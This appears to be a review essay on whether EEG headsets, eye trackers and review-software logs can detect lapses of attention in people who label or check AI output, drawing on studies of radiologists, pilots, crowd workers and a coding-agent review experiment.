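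The test also used equal numbers of windows with and without errors, although errors are much rarer in normal work. The published precision and recall for new pilots imply that the model wrongly flagged about 13% of error-free windows. If an error occurred in one second in a hundred, the model would catch 83% of the errors but raise about 15 false alarms for each one it caught. Averaging over longer periods would reduce the false alarms but slow the response.

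*Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring* (Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 studies that recorded EEG and eye movements at the same time, 25 of which trained classifiers. Combining the two signals was generally more accurate than using either alone, and it helped to separate fatigue, mental workload and stress, which look alike on a single sensor. The studies varied too much for the researchers to calculate an average improvement.

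Almost none of this research shows whether the methods would work for people who read for a living. Rivas-Vidal and colleagues excluded reading tasks because they did not target a specific mental state. The in-flight tasks and the simulator in Festa and colleagues both required people to respond to changing displays. That is a little like supervising an agent live, but not much like comparing two essays or reading through changed files. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* warns against applying results from simple laboratory tasks to real work without new testing. It also concludes that no viable pilot monitoring system is in operation yet, despite decades of research and strong reasons to want one.

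### Caps, headsets and earbuds

Reviewers are unlikely to agree to wear a gel cap for a full working day, so employers would probably use something smaller. *Neurotech at Work* (Farahany, 2023) describes two products already on sale. SmartCap's headband monitors fatigue in truck drivers and miners, and Emotiv's MN8 earbuds monitor attention. The earbuds have one electrode in each ear and can also be used for music and phone calls.

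Cheaper equipment can detect some brain responses. Vi and Subramanian (2012), cited by McGuire and Moshfeghi, used consumer headsets in a controlled setting and reliably detected people's responses to their own errors. Vi and colleagues later also detected the response in people watching someone else make the error, which is closer to what an overseer does. These experiments had two advantages over a general attention score from earbuds, because a headset records from more places than two earbuds can and the researchers were looking for a sharp response to a known event. Signal quality also varies with hair type, which matters for fairness.

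Emotiv developed the score for its earbuds by having volunteers wear them together with a 14-channel headset, then training a model to find the headset's signs of attention and stress in the earbuds' two-channel data. This method can show that the earbuds reproduce the headset's results, but not that those results measure attention accurately or that people with low scores miss more faults. In 2020 Vice reported that some neurologists doubted whether two electrodes could provide meaningful data about performance at work. Independent tests that compared the score with missed faults in office work would help settle the question.

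Emotiv has considered code review as a use for its earbuds. In an example reported by Fast Company Middle East, Olivier Oullier, then the company's president, described an imaginary data scientist who wears them while reviewing code after hours of video calls. Her alpha activity serves as the index of her attention. The example describes how the earbuds would fit into a reviewer's day but doesn't include a count of the bugs she found. Emotiv and the software company SAP also built Focus UX, a system that gives employees and their managers feedback on attention and stress.

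Zander Labs, a German neurotechnology company, describes the quality of its portable equipment as "approaching the 64-channel gold standard" in *Bringing the lab into the real world*. Even if that is right, it concerns only the quality of the recording.

Sellers also promise gains in output. Neurable, another neurotechnology company, says its prompts to take a break can raise productivity by up to 12% an hour. Fortune (2018) reported an estimate that brain sensors had raised revenue at one Chinese power grid by 2 billion yuan, about $315 million. A grid's revenue also depends on demand, prices and other factors, so comparing revenue before and after does little to show the sensors' effect. Even a well-measured rise in output would be weak evidence of better oversight, because a reviewer can get through more items by checking each one less.

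### InnerEye and the tagging of images

*Are You Ready for Workplace Brain Scanning?* describes the workplace use closest to AI labelling, a system from the Israeli company InnerEye that lets experts tag images without pressing a button. The expert wears a seven-channel EEG headset and views images at three a second for X-rays of luggage and up to ten a second for simpler material. A deep-learning model analyses the EEG signal for the brain's response to a target, such as a gun in a suitcase. According to InnerEye, the brain takes about 300 milliseconds to decide whether an image contains a target, and most of the time in ordinary tagging is spent planning and making the physical response. At ten images a second, three more images have appeared by the time the brain reaches a decision on the first, so the software has to match each response to the right image.

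Experts must pay close attention throughout a session of up to 20 minutes. If they blink or briefly stop concentrating, the system detects it and shows the missed images again. This is a sensible use of an imperfect attention signal, because a false alarm adds only a fraction of a second of viewing. Repeating a review of a long document would take much longer.

InnerEye says its method is as accurate as manual tagging and, for security screening, about ten times as fast, and that two experts working redundantly could oversee 15 scanners. It also uses the brain responses to train image-recognition models. But an attentive expert can still mistake a hairdryer for a gun, and the EEG would presumably show a target response, as it would for a real gun. Someone has to compare the tags with what was in the bags to find out whether the expert was right. The method also depends on recognising a target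 at a glance, and nobody can tell in a third of a second whether a source cited in an AI's answer exists.

### Brain recordings as training data for robots

Encord, which supplies AI training data, employs people to produce examples for robots to learn from. According to its *Real-world training data collection for Physical AI*, operators carry out everyday tasks with a customer's robot while Encord records sensor data and video from the operator's viewpoint. In 2026 Encord and Zander Labs ran a trial with people producing this kind of data.

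Zander Labs' *Aligned Machines* describes the company's headsets, which capture EEG during real-world tasks, and its software, which turns the signals into training data and rewards for AI systems. The idea is that models learn from what people write and build but miss how they perceive and decide. Zander Labs' *Neuroadaptive AI* (2025) calls the underlying technology a passive brain-computer interface, meaning one that decodes a person's mental state without any deliberate action on their part.

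The people in such a trial demonstrate tasks for AI systems to learn from, rather than checking what a system has done. A recording might show that an operator was concentrating while stacking plates, or was surprised when one slipped, but not whether the operator stacked them well, which is easier to judge from the video. If the brain signals are used as rewards, the operator's mistakes matter more, because the robot may learn to repeat actions the operator wrongly thought were correct.

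Brain signals might be more useful for catching doubts that reviewers don't act on. *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026) reports on a system that detects from brainwaves when a person feels that an AI has misunderstood them, so that the AI could try to correct itself. InnerEye's founder, Amir Geva, likewise says the company can see uncertainty in an expert's brain waves. A similar detector could flag approvals where the reviewer had misgivings but deferred to the AI anyway. It wouldn't catch faults that the reviewer overlooked, because there would be no misgivings to detect, and the recording could look the same as one from a correct approval.

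## Measuring attention from the eyes

Unlike EEG, eye tracking can show which part of an item a reviewer looked at. It is also easier to introduce at work, since most trackers don't touch the body and a laptop camera may be enough. However, research on radiologists and control-room tasks suggests that people often fail to take in what they look at.

### How a tracker estimates gaze

Most dedicated trackers sit below the screen and shine infrared light at the eyes. The light makes a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. A camera films the eyes, and software finds this reflection and the centre of the pupil. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to the reflection, so the software can use the gap between them to estimate the direction of gaze. The user first calibrates the tracker by looking at a series of dots in known positions, which allows the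 software to convert that direction into a point on the screen.

A webcam has no infrared light, so its software estimates gaze from the appearance of the eyes and face in ordinary video, usually with a machine-learning model. Poor lighting or a turn of the head can easily make the estimate wrong. Its errors are also larger than an infrared tracker's. For someone sitting 65 cm from the screen, an error of 1.5 degrees is 1.7 cm, or nearly three lines of code on a 27-inch monitor at a common text size. An error of 4 degrees, which is not unusual for a webcam, is 4.5 cm, or about seven lines. Glasses and eye shape can make either kind of tracker less accurate.

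### What the eyes indicate

| Measure | Definition | Usual interpretation | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | A pause of the eyes on one spot, often for about a quarter of a second | Where the person looked; longer pauses suggest deeper processing | Unclear or difficult text |
| Saccade | A fast jump from one fixation to the next | How the person is searching | Screen layout |
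| Blink rate | Blinks per minute | Sleepiness | Dry air |
| Pupil size | Diameter of the pupil | Mental effort | Brightness, medication |
| PERCLOS | Share of time that the eyelids are at least 80% closed | Sleepiness | Looking down |

If someone's eyelids are at least 80% closed for 6 seconds in a minute, their PERCLOS is 10%. Ordinary blinks add little. Fifteen blinks in a minute, each closing the eyelids that far for a tenth of a second, add 2.5 percentage points.

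PERCLOS seems to be a better guide to sleepiness than blink rate. *Physiological markers of vigilance variation in a supervisory task* describes two laboratory experiments for a project on pilots. In the first, people's reactions slowed during a standard vigilance test, and PERCLOS and EEG alpha activity changed with them, but blink rate did not. The second experiment combined supervision with detecting alarms. PERCLOS still appeared to follow falling alertness, but alpha did not, perhaps because the signal was noisy and there were few participants.

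Sleepiness is only one cause of lapses, though. A reviewer who is awake but thinking about dinner has a normal PERCLOS. Pupil size might show that the reviewer has stopped making an effort, but pupils also respond strongly to light. When a reviewer switches from a dark code editor to a white web page, their pupils shrink whether or not they are concentrating.

### Mind-wandering during reading

To detect mind-wandering, researchers interrupt people as they read and ask whether their minds were on the text. They then train a model to predict the answers from the eye movements just before each interruption. In 2016 Robert Bixler and Sidney D'Mello tested a model of this kind on readers whose data they had not used to train it. Its predictions were correct 72% of the time for questions at the end of a page, compared with 60% by chance, and 67% of the time for questions in the middle of a page,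 compared with 59% by chance.

The better of these results is 30% of the way from chance to a perfect score. The model was also trained on readers' reports of their own mental states, and Welhaf and colleagues found that such reports agree only loosely with how well people perform. The model may be good enough for suggesting breaks, but an employer could not use it to judge a particular approval.

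During mind-wandering, some fixations lasted longer, readers skipped more words and their pupil size varied more. General features such as the length of fixations helped the model more than features tied to particular words. This is mildly encouraging for webcams because they usually can't tell which word someone is reading. In 2023, Hutt and colleagues tested whether webcams could detect mind-wandering and comprehension errors, and *WebQAmGaze* (2023) provides webcam recordings of people reading in several languages. But a gaze error of several lines also makes it harder to tell where one fixation ends and the next begins, so a webcam will probably do worse than an infrared tracker.

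Much of this research concerns students, including the work covered by the systematic review *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (2026). Students usually read a text from start to finish to learn from it. A code reviewer jumps between a function and the places that call it, skips familiar lines and may stare at one expression for ten seconds. A model trained on data from students could misclassify this careful work as mind-wandering.

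### Looking without seeing

People can look straight at something and not notice it. In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. Each scan was a stack of images through the chest, and the last stack included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than half of those twenty had looked directly at it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reports that the radiologists' eyes rested on the gorilla for a third of a second on average.

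The radiologists had no reason to look for a gorilla in a lung scan, so the result applies best to faults that a reviewer isn't expecting, such as a private address in an answer that the reviewer is checking for factual errors. In a later experiment with a more realistic surprise, fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 66% failed to report a large breast mass in the last scan. Some of them may not have looked at the mass, because it lay outside the chest wall and they were searching inside it.

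Radiologists also miss things they are searching for even when they look at them. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine recorded eye movements during searches for nodules on chest X-rays and divided the misses into three types. In a search error, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In a recognition error, their gaze stayed within 2.8 degrees of it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took to mean that the radiologist did not pick it out from the background. In a decision error, the gaze stayed longer, which suggests that the radiologist noticed something but judged it harmless. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

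The boundary between recognition and decision errors is rough. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single time limit will misclassify some misses. The proportion of each type of error also depends on the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites a study of virtual flights through the colon in which search errors were almost non-existent and most misses were recognition errors.

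Monitoring a computer screen for warnings is closer to the work of an agent supervisor. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, had 26 students monitor a simulated airspace for 50 minutes and record the type of each warning that appeared. The students never looked at 328 of the warnings. They looked at another 109 without recording them, and recorded the wrong type for 95. The number and total length of fixations per warning did not differ significantly between the warnings students looked at but didn't record and the warnings they recorded correctly.

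Some other measures did differ. When students recorded a warning correctly, their saccades were larger and they tended to look at the warning sooner. The saccades may have been larger only because students had to look at another part of the screen to record the warning. Right pupil size also differed, but left pupil size did not, which is odd because the two pupils normally change together. Li and colleagues' best model distinguished the four outcomes with up to 80% precision. Part of that precision follows from how the outcomes were defined, since a warning that nobody looked at has no fixations.

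### Checking the data and following the machine anyway

An overseer who looks at evidence against an AI's answer may still accept the answer. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this with engineering students who managed a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could check its diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and flow rates. The researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfect. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

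Eighteen of the 42 students who had the aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The readings were clear enough, since 13 of 14 students working without the aid identified the same fault correctly. The students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent their usual time.

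Manzey and colleagues logged students' clicks rather than tracking their eyes. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so some students may have opened a reading and hardly glanced at it. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey therefore asked the 88 students in a second experiment what they had seen. Eleven students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 5 of them had opened all the necessary readings. Four of these 5 could not correctly recall what the readings showed, and 3 of those 4 said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth had seen the contradiction but accepted the diagnosis anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

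Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 had similar trouble recalling the readings. This supports the explanation that most of the students who checked everything and still accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at the readings without taking them in. But the evidence comes from very few people, and accepting the diagnosis might itself have led students to misremember the readings as fitting it.

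### How many misses gaze could reveal

Gaze data is easiest to interpret when someone never looked at the thing they missed. The share of such misses varies widely between tasks.

| Task | Source | Share of misses without a full look |
|---|---|---|
| Finding nodules on chest X-rays | Kundel and Nodine, in Wu and Wolfe | About 30% |
| Finding abnormalities in medical images | Samuel and colleagues, in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* | About 10% |
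| Recording warnings about aircraft | Li and colleagues | 62% (328 of 532) |
| Checking a wrong diagnosis, first experiment | Manzey and colleagues | 39% (7 of 18) |
| Checking a wrong diagnosis, second experiment | Reichenbach and colleagues | 55% (6 of 11) |

The figures are not strictly comparable. In the life-support experiments, students who left any necessary reading unopened count as not having fully looked, and the aircraft figure includes misread warnings as misses. Even so, people in these studies had looked at what they missed in roughly 40% to 90% of cases.

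Gaze could help somewhat with the rest. A very brief look at a complicated passage is a reason for suspicion, although the reviewer may have already known the passage. If a reviewer looked at a fault for a long time but did not report it, that could prompt a second look. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tried this in 1990 by showing radiologists where their gaze had lingered, and it helped. Wu and Wolfe note that feedback about gaze has been less useful in other settings.

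Gaze is least informative about a reviewer who reads at a normal pace while thinking of something else, or who sees the problem but defers to the AI. To use the students' failure to slow down at the contradictory readings as a signal, an employer would have to know which passages contradicted the AI's answer. An employer who knew that could check whether the reviewer objected instead.

### Refuting a claimed review

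If an eye tracker shows that a reviewer never looked at a passage they claim to have read, the claim is probably false. But a record of them looking at the passage does not prove that they understood it.

A conscientious reviewer could sincerely believe they had checked a part of a document that they had skipped. Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe showed people a scene for three seconds and then asked them to click on 12 places where they had looked. Wu and Wolfe report that people's answers were no better than their guesses about where someone else would have looked. Memory of reading a document may well be better than memory of a three-second glance.

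But skipping is often sensible. One study found that radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue in a scan but covered 75% of the nodules, and looking at less of an image is a common sign of growing expertise. Wu and Wolfe argue that it would be foolish to make radiologists look at every part of an image before moving on. An employer who wants to use gaze data to show that a review was inadequate would first have to decide which passages every reviewer must look at.

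Suppose a coding agent has changed 600 lines, and company rules require a person to read one 15-line function that controls who may delete customer records. The reviewer approves the change after eight minutes and says they read the function. If the function never appeared on the screen, the company can tell this from an ordinary software log, without eye tracking.

If the function did appear on screen, gaze data can help show whether the reviewer read it. With an error of 1.5 degrees, the software should count any fixation on the function or within three lines of it, a band of 21 lines. If the reviewer's eyes never entered that band, they almost certainly didn't read the function on that screen during that session. This inference is safer for text than for scans, because people can read small print only close to where they are looking, whereas a radiologist can spot a nodule a few degrees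 away. With a webcam's error of 4 degrees, the band grows to about 29 lines, more than half of what fits on the monitor. A reviewer who read only the neighbouring code would then seem to have looked at the function.

Missing data weaken the inference that the reviewer did not read the function. A tracker that loses the eyes for 4% of an eight-minute session misses about 19 seconds, which may be long enough to read 15 lines. The employer would have to check whether the function was on the screen during the gaps, and whether the reviewer had read it the day before or opened it on a second monitor.

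If the reviewer spent two seconds on the function, they made about eight fixations, roughly one for every two lines. That is too few for a careful first reading but could be enough to confirm that a familiar function had changed only slightly. If they spent 40 seconds on it, they can truthfully say they looked at it. But they may still have missed that it lets any logged-in user delete records, or the fault may be in another file that the agent did not change.

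### Gaze alerts in an airport control room

Software can also use gaze during the work to point out what someone is neglecting. This may suit someone supervising several agents at once, which somewhat resembles security surveillance. Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026), in *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*, tested a tool called Scantracker in the operations centre of Quebec City Airport, where staff monitor 60 camera feeds on a video wall. Operators wore a Microsoft HoloLens 2, a headset that tracks the eyes and can overlay images on the wearer's view. Yellow marks flashed around a camera the operator had ignored, and an orange bar appeared around one they had watched for too long. When their eye movements indicated falling vigilance, a small coffee cup icon appeared, prompting a ten-second rest.

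Ten operators took part over 25 sessions of about an hour each, but only four of them used Scantracker. The tracking produced valid gaze data 96% of the time. Operators with the tool reported about the same workload as those without it. Those who used it rated the usefulness of the alerts for neglected cameras at 4 out of 10 on average, the vigilance alerts at 3.6 and the alerts for overwatched cameras at 2.3. One operator said the tool was a useful reminder to look at the cameras while doing other work. Another found it harder to concentrate on paperwork: "I was constantly waiting for other notifications".

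Marois and colleagues did not measure whether operators caught more incidents, partly because security rules prevented them from intervening in real surveillance. In an earlier simulation, Scantracker changed how people searched the screens but did not help them catch more incidents. A similar tool called EyeFrame, tested in a simulated rescue mission, put red frames around the map panels that the user had neglected. People rescued more targets with it, especially when they supervised more than six semi-autonomous agents. So alerts about neglect can improve results in at least some tasks, but four operators' opinions of Scantracker don't show that it does so in an airport.

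Scantracker's vigilance model treats slow eye movements as a possible sign of fading attention, but an operator's eyes may also move slowly when they read an email. The researchers therefore made the software wait an extra 20 seconds before sending a vigilance alert if the operator was looking at their desk monitors. For most people who review AI output, reading is the job, so an extra 20 seconds would rarely be enough to prevent false alerts.

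## Measuring attention from review behaviour, and a test of all the signals together

Review software already records much of what reviewers do, so an employer can look for signs of inattention without attaching a sensor or filming anyone's eyes. These records include how long an item stayed open, whether the reviewer scrolled to the end, when they paused, which tests they ran and how often they approved items.

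### What a review log can show

The time a labeler spends on an item means little unless we know how long the item is. The chatbot comparisons in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) averaged 356 words, counting the request and both answers. Reading one takes about a minute and a half at 240 words a minute. A labeler who chooses after ten seconds has had time to read only about 40 words, though they may still have chosen correctly if, for instance, one answer opened with an obvious blunder. A long time is harder to interpret, because the labeler may have spent it thinking or doing something else.

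Scrolling has the same weakness, since people can scroll past text without reading it. Pauses are ambiguous too. *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (2020) used click records to find careless participants on a geopolitical forecasting website, but its method could not distinguish people who had stopped working from people reading the news in another tab. Someone reviewing AI output may also leave the page to check whether a cited source exists, which may be the most diligent thing they do. Running a test is better evidence of checking than a pause, provided the test exercises the faulty code.

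An employer can look for drift over a shift by comparing a reviewer's late decisions with their early ones. Suppose an agent supervisor handles 100 permission prompts an hour and refuses 3 in the first hour but only 1 in the last. The drop could be due to fatigue, but it could also be chance, since a supervisor who refuses 3% of prompts at random would refuse one or none in about 19% of hours. The later prompts may also have been safer. Drift in time per item is easier to detect because every item provides a measurement, but people also speed up as they learn the work.

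### Reaction time as a test of alertness

The psychomotor vigilance test, or PVT, measures alertness with a task separate from the person's work. For ten minutes, the person watches a rectangle on a screen. At random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, a stopwatch starts, and they press a button as fast as they can. A response slower than 500 milliseconds traditionally counts as a lapse. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* calls delays of more than 3 seconds "behavioural microsleeps", because people's eyes are closed in about 95% of them.

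An employer could use the PVT to check whether someone is too sleepy to start a night shift, but repeating it every two hours would take 40 minutes out of an eight-hour day. A three-minute version exists, but Antler, Yamazaki and colleagues (2022), in *The 3-Minute Psychomotor Vigilance Test Demonstrates Inadequate Convergent Validity*, found that it was not an adequate substitute. They gave both versions to 83 adults during normal sleep, five nights of restricted sleep, 36 hours without sleep and several nights of recovery. Even with the full test, an employer would learn little about whether someone is bored with a particular job.

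Response times from the task itself can reveal briefer changes. *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting* traces the idea to the psychologist Arthur Bills, who noticed that people doing repetitive mental work occasionally took more than twice their average time to respond. These "blocks" became more frequent as the work went on. Bertelson and Joffe later found that responses slowed and errors increased just before a block, and performance improved after it, as if the person had taken a short rest.

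More recent experiments use such patterns while the task is still running. *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks* (Shelat, Schooler and Giesbrecht, 2024) reviews studies in which software sets limits based on a person's own response times and triggers an event when those times cross a limit. Certain patterns of response times preceded both errors and reports of mind-wandering. The method needs no equipment, and because it compares people with themselves, it avoids some of the trouble that EEG models have with new users.

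Measuring attention from review behaviour requires a steady stream of similar responses, which monotonous laboratory tasks provide. A supervisor clicking through permission prompts produces something fairly close. But a run of fast approvals could mean that the supervisor has stopped reading or that the agent has sent the same harmless command twelve times. A developer who approves one large change after eight minutes has given only one response, which is too few for software to find a pattern.

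### Predicting the quality of labels

Much of the research on behavioural traces concerns crowd workers, who do small tasks online. In *Instrumenting the Crowd*, Rzeszotarski and Kittur proposed predicting the quality of workers' output from how they worked, in addition to checking their answers. Kazai and Zitouni extended the idea by using trained judges' behaviour as a standard for workers who rated how well web pages matched a search. This nearly doubled classification accuracy in some tasks, but it required trained judges. *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018) also used search results, and built models to predict both whether each label was correct and how accurate each worker was.

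*LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent system for a project in which volunteers mark obstacles for people with disabilities, such as missing kerb ramps, in street images. The system gives a volunteer advice as soon as it predicts a mistake. Researchers wrote rules about the task and users' behaviour, each of which indicates whether a label is likely to be wrong. The software combines the rules' outputs to train a model, then refines it with as few as 50 expert-checked labels. In an experiment with 34 people, the advice made labels 19.2% more precise without slowing the work. Because the model uses knowledge of streets as well as behaviour, the result doesn't show how much the behavioural data contributed.

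How well time predicts quality depends on the task. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers answered questions about videos. The correlation between the time they took and the share of real events they found was 0.227, so time accounted for about 5% of the variation. The correlation between time and the share of their labels that were right was 0.036. *Clickstream analysis for crowd-based object segmentation with confidence* (2016) describes earlier work on tracing the outlines of objects in images, in which the time taken and the number of points in the outline predicted quality well. A closer outline needs more points, and each point takes time to place. When a reviewer chooses between two answers, the choice doesn't show how carefully they read them.

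Researchers also disagree about how much a worker's accuracy varies. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* found that accuracy was extremely stable over long periods and could be predicted from a worker's first five tasks. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (2019) assumes that attention and label quality change over time, and its model improved the combined labels on three real datasets and one partly simulated one. Both can be right, since someone may have a bad half hour every afternoon and still have the same average every month. If accuracy differs much more between people than it changes within each person, an employer would gain more from choosing good reviewers than from monitoring them continuously.

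Developers often can't check old training data for lapses in attention, because the datasets available for analysis typically contain the request, the answers and the label, but nothing about the labeler's condition (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). Inconsistent labels are a poor sign of inattention. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer questions about values without having a settled opinion, so a fully attentive person might give two different answers to the same question. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who removes such people as inattentive could therefore substantially change what the model learns about harm.

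### Attention checks in code completion

To link traces to attention more directly, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026, *To Tab or Not to Tab*) built Clover, a tool that suggests one line of code at a time. Clover occasionally suggested a line that conflicted with the programmer's goal, such as one that lowered a counter instead of raising it. These lines were attention checks, and programmers failed a check if they accepted the line. The 55 participants, all students in a first-year programming course, had an hour to solve one problem and did not know about the checks.

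Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the tab key failed more checks, with a correlation of 0.73. This is partly true by definition, because accepting a planted line counts as a failure and also raises the acceptance rate. A student who accepted no suggestions would pass every check without reading any of them. In signal detection terms, the acceptance rate mostly reflects the criterion. Comparing how often each student accepted planted and genuine lines would show whether the student could tell the two apart.

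Students who waited longer before acting on a suggestion failed somewhat fewer checks (a correlation of −0.26). But the average wait was 12.2 seconds, which is a long time to read one line. The measure also includes suggestions that students ignored (about 36 per person, versus 18 accepted), so some long waits probably came from students who were thinking about something else in their program. Failing more checks was only weakly correlated with solving less of the problem (−0.17). Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single measure reliably captures critical engagement.

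### The effort of checking

Traces can also show how much work it takes to check an AI's output. Fan, Liu and colleagues gave 60 people three Python tasks, with no AI or with one of three kinds of AI assistance. According to CHI 2026 map, a site that reviews papers from a human-computer interaction conference, their paper *When Help Hurts* (2026) combines several traces into an index of "verification load". The index includes failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, rewritten code, pauses and switches. AI assistance reduced workload and improved correctness, but stress and fatigue still rose from task to task. Verification load partly explained the rise.

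*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased workload when people had to understand existing code. The paper attributes this to people having to compare the AI's account with their own as well as understand the code. People who knew the programming language better read more efficiently without AI, but the extra work of dealing with the AI was no smaller for them. The difference from Fan and colleagues' result may come from the task. An assistant that writes code saves the person work, whereas one that explains code still leaves them to read it and adds an explanation to check.

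Developers describe the same burden in interviews. One participant in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said that AI made them work harder: "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". An employer who monitored this person for strain might conclude that they were becoming unreliable, even though the strain came from careful checking.

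### Silent defects in an agent's code

The coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, who also recorded participants' behaviour, gaze, heart activity and breathing, is the most direct test of these signals on AI review. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent got one task right, made a silent mistake in another and made a visible mistake in the third. The silent mistakes passed the automatic checks, but the visible ones failed them and came with a comment explaining the problem. The order of the three conditions varied between participants.

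Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. Eye-tracking glasses recorded gaze and first-person video, a Garmin watch recorded heart and breathing measurements, and software logged keystrokes, cursor movements and tests. After each task, participants rated their confidence in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work.

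The silent defects were ordinary programming mistakes. In one task, the code added up gym members' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In another, code that should have merged only overlapping classes in a timetable also merged classes that started just as the previous one ended. Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (One of the 72 planned cases had no usable result.) In 34 of the 43 failures, or 79%, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

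| Measure | Defect resolved | Defect not resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first round (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence, second round (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Self-rated thoroughness (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 0.622 | 0.425 |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Heart and breathing measures | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

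Self-rated thoroughness was a better guide than confidence, at least when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. Comparing ratings between people was less useful, because someone who generally gave high ratings was not necessarily more thorough than someone who gave low ones.

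The gaze results depended on the method of comparison. Across all participants, people made fewer fixations per minute when they resolved a defect. But the sixteen participants who had one success and one failure made about seven more per minute when they succeeded. The pooled difference may therefore come mainly from differences between people. The watch data showed arousal falling gradually over the session, probably as participants settled in, but did not distinguish successes from failures. The heart signal from the glasses was too noisy to use.

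### Where the checks failed

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But in 23 cases they did only general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they investigated a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In the refund task, for example, a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero, so anyone who tried this would see the wrong total.

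In 5 of the 35 cases where participants saw the wrong total, they did not realise what it meant, much like the students who opened the contradictory readings in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. Participants recognised the defect in the other 30 cases and repaired it in 26. They resolved two more defects in other ways, one through a general check and one by reading and editing the code.

An activity log would not have shown how much people improved between rounds. They did extra checks in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, and they understood the results more often. This may be due to practice or to the feedback they received after the first round.

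A recent failure may also have made people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this effect is real, one correct task is enough to make people relax again, but the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people.

### What the extra time means

The five-minute difference between resolved and unresolved defects includes time spent on repairs, which makes it less promising as a signal of attention. A participant who found a defect had to correct the code or ask the agent to do so, then check the new version. If that took three minutes, people who succeeded spent only two minutes longer on everything else. An employer also wouldn't need review time to tell that someone had repaired a defect, because the log would contain the corrected code. It would be more useful to compare how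 long people spent checking before they first noticed a problem, but the published averages don't separate that time from repair time.

Time without typing has a similar problem. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing for a resolved defect and 2.5 for an unresolved one, so about four of the five extra minutes passed without typing. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants may have been reading or thinking about unusual cases, which is plausible, but some may have been waiting for the agent to rewrite the code. Fan and colleagues' index also counts pauses towards the burden of verification, so the same behaviour can be a sign of strain in one study and of care in another.

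Even if the pauses reflected careful thought, they would be a weak basis for judging a single review. The two groups' averages differed by 1.29 standard deviations. If both groups' values followed bell curves of the same width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 74% of cases correctly. Calling every defect unresolved would already be right in 61% of cases.

Task difficulty makes it still harder to set a standard for time.

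| Task | Silent defects resolved | Average time | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping classes | 1 of 12 | 8.7 minutes | 4.08 |
| Listing who attended each class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 minutes | 4.08 |
| Finding the current status of machines | 4 of 12 | 7.9 minutes | 4.00 |
| Ordering a waiting list | 5 of 11 | 6.4 minutes | 4.27 |
| Combining duplicate tags | 6 of 12 | 10.1 minutes | 3.83 |
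| Adding up charges and refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 minutes | 4.50 |

Participants did best on the refund task, which they also finished fastest. They spent over two and a half minutes longer on the timetable task on average, and all but one failed it. An employer who judged reviews by total time would have trusted the timetable reviews more. To avoid this mistake, the employer would need to know how long each item should take, which is hard when every piece of AI output is new.

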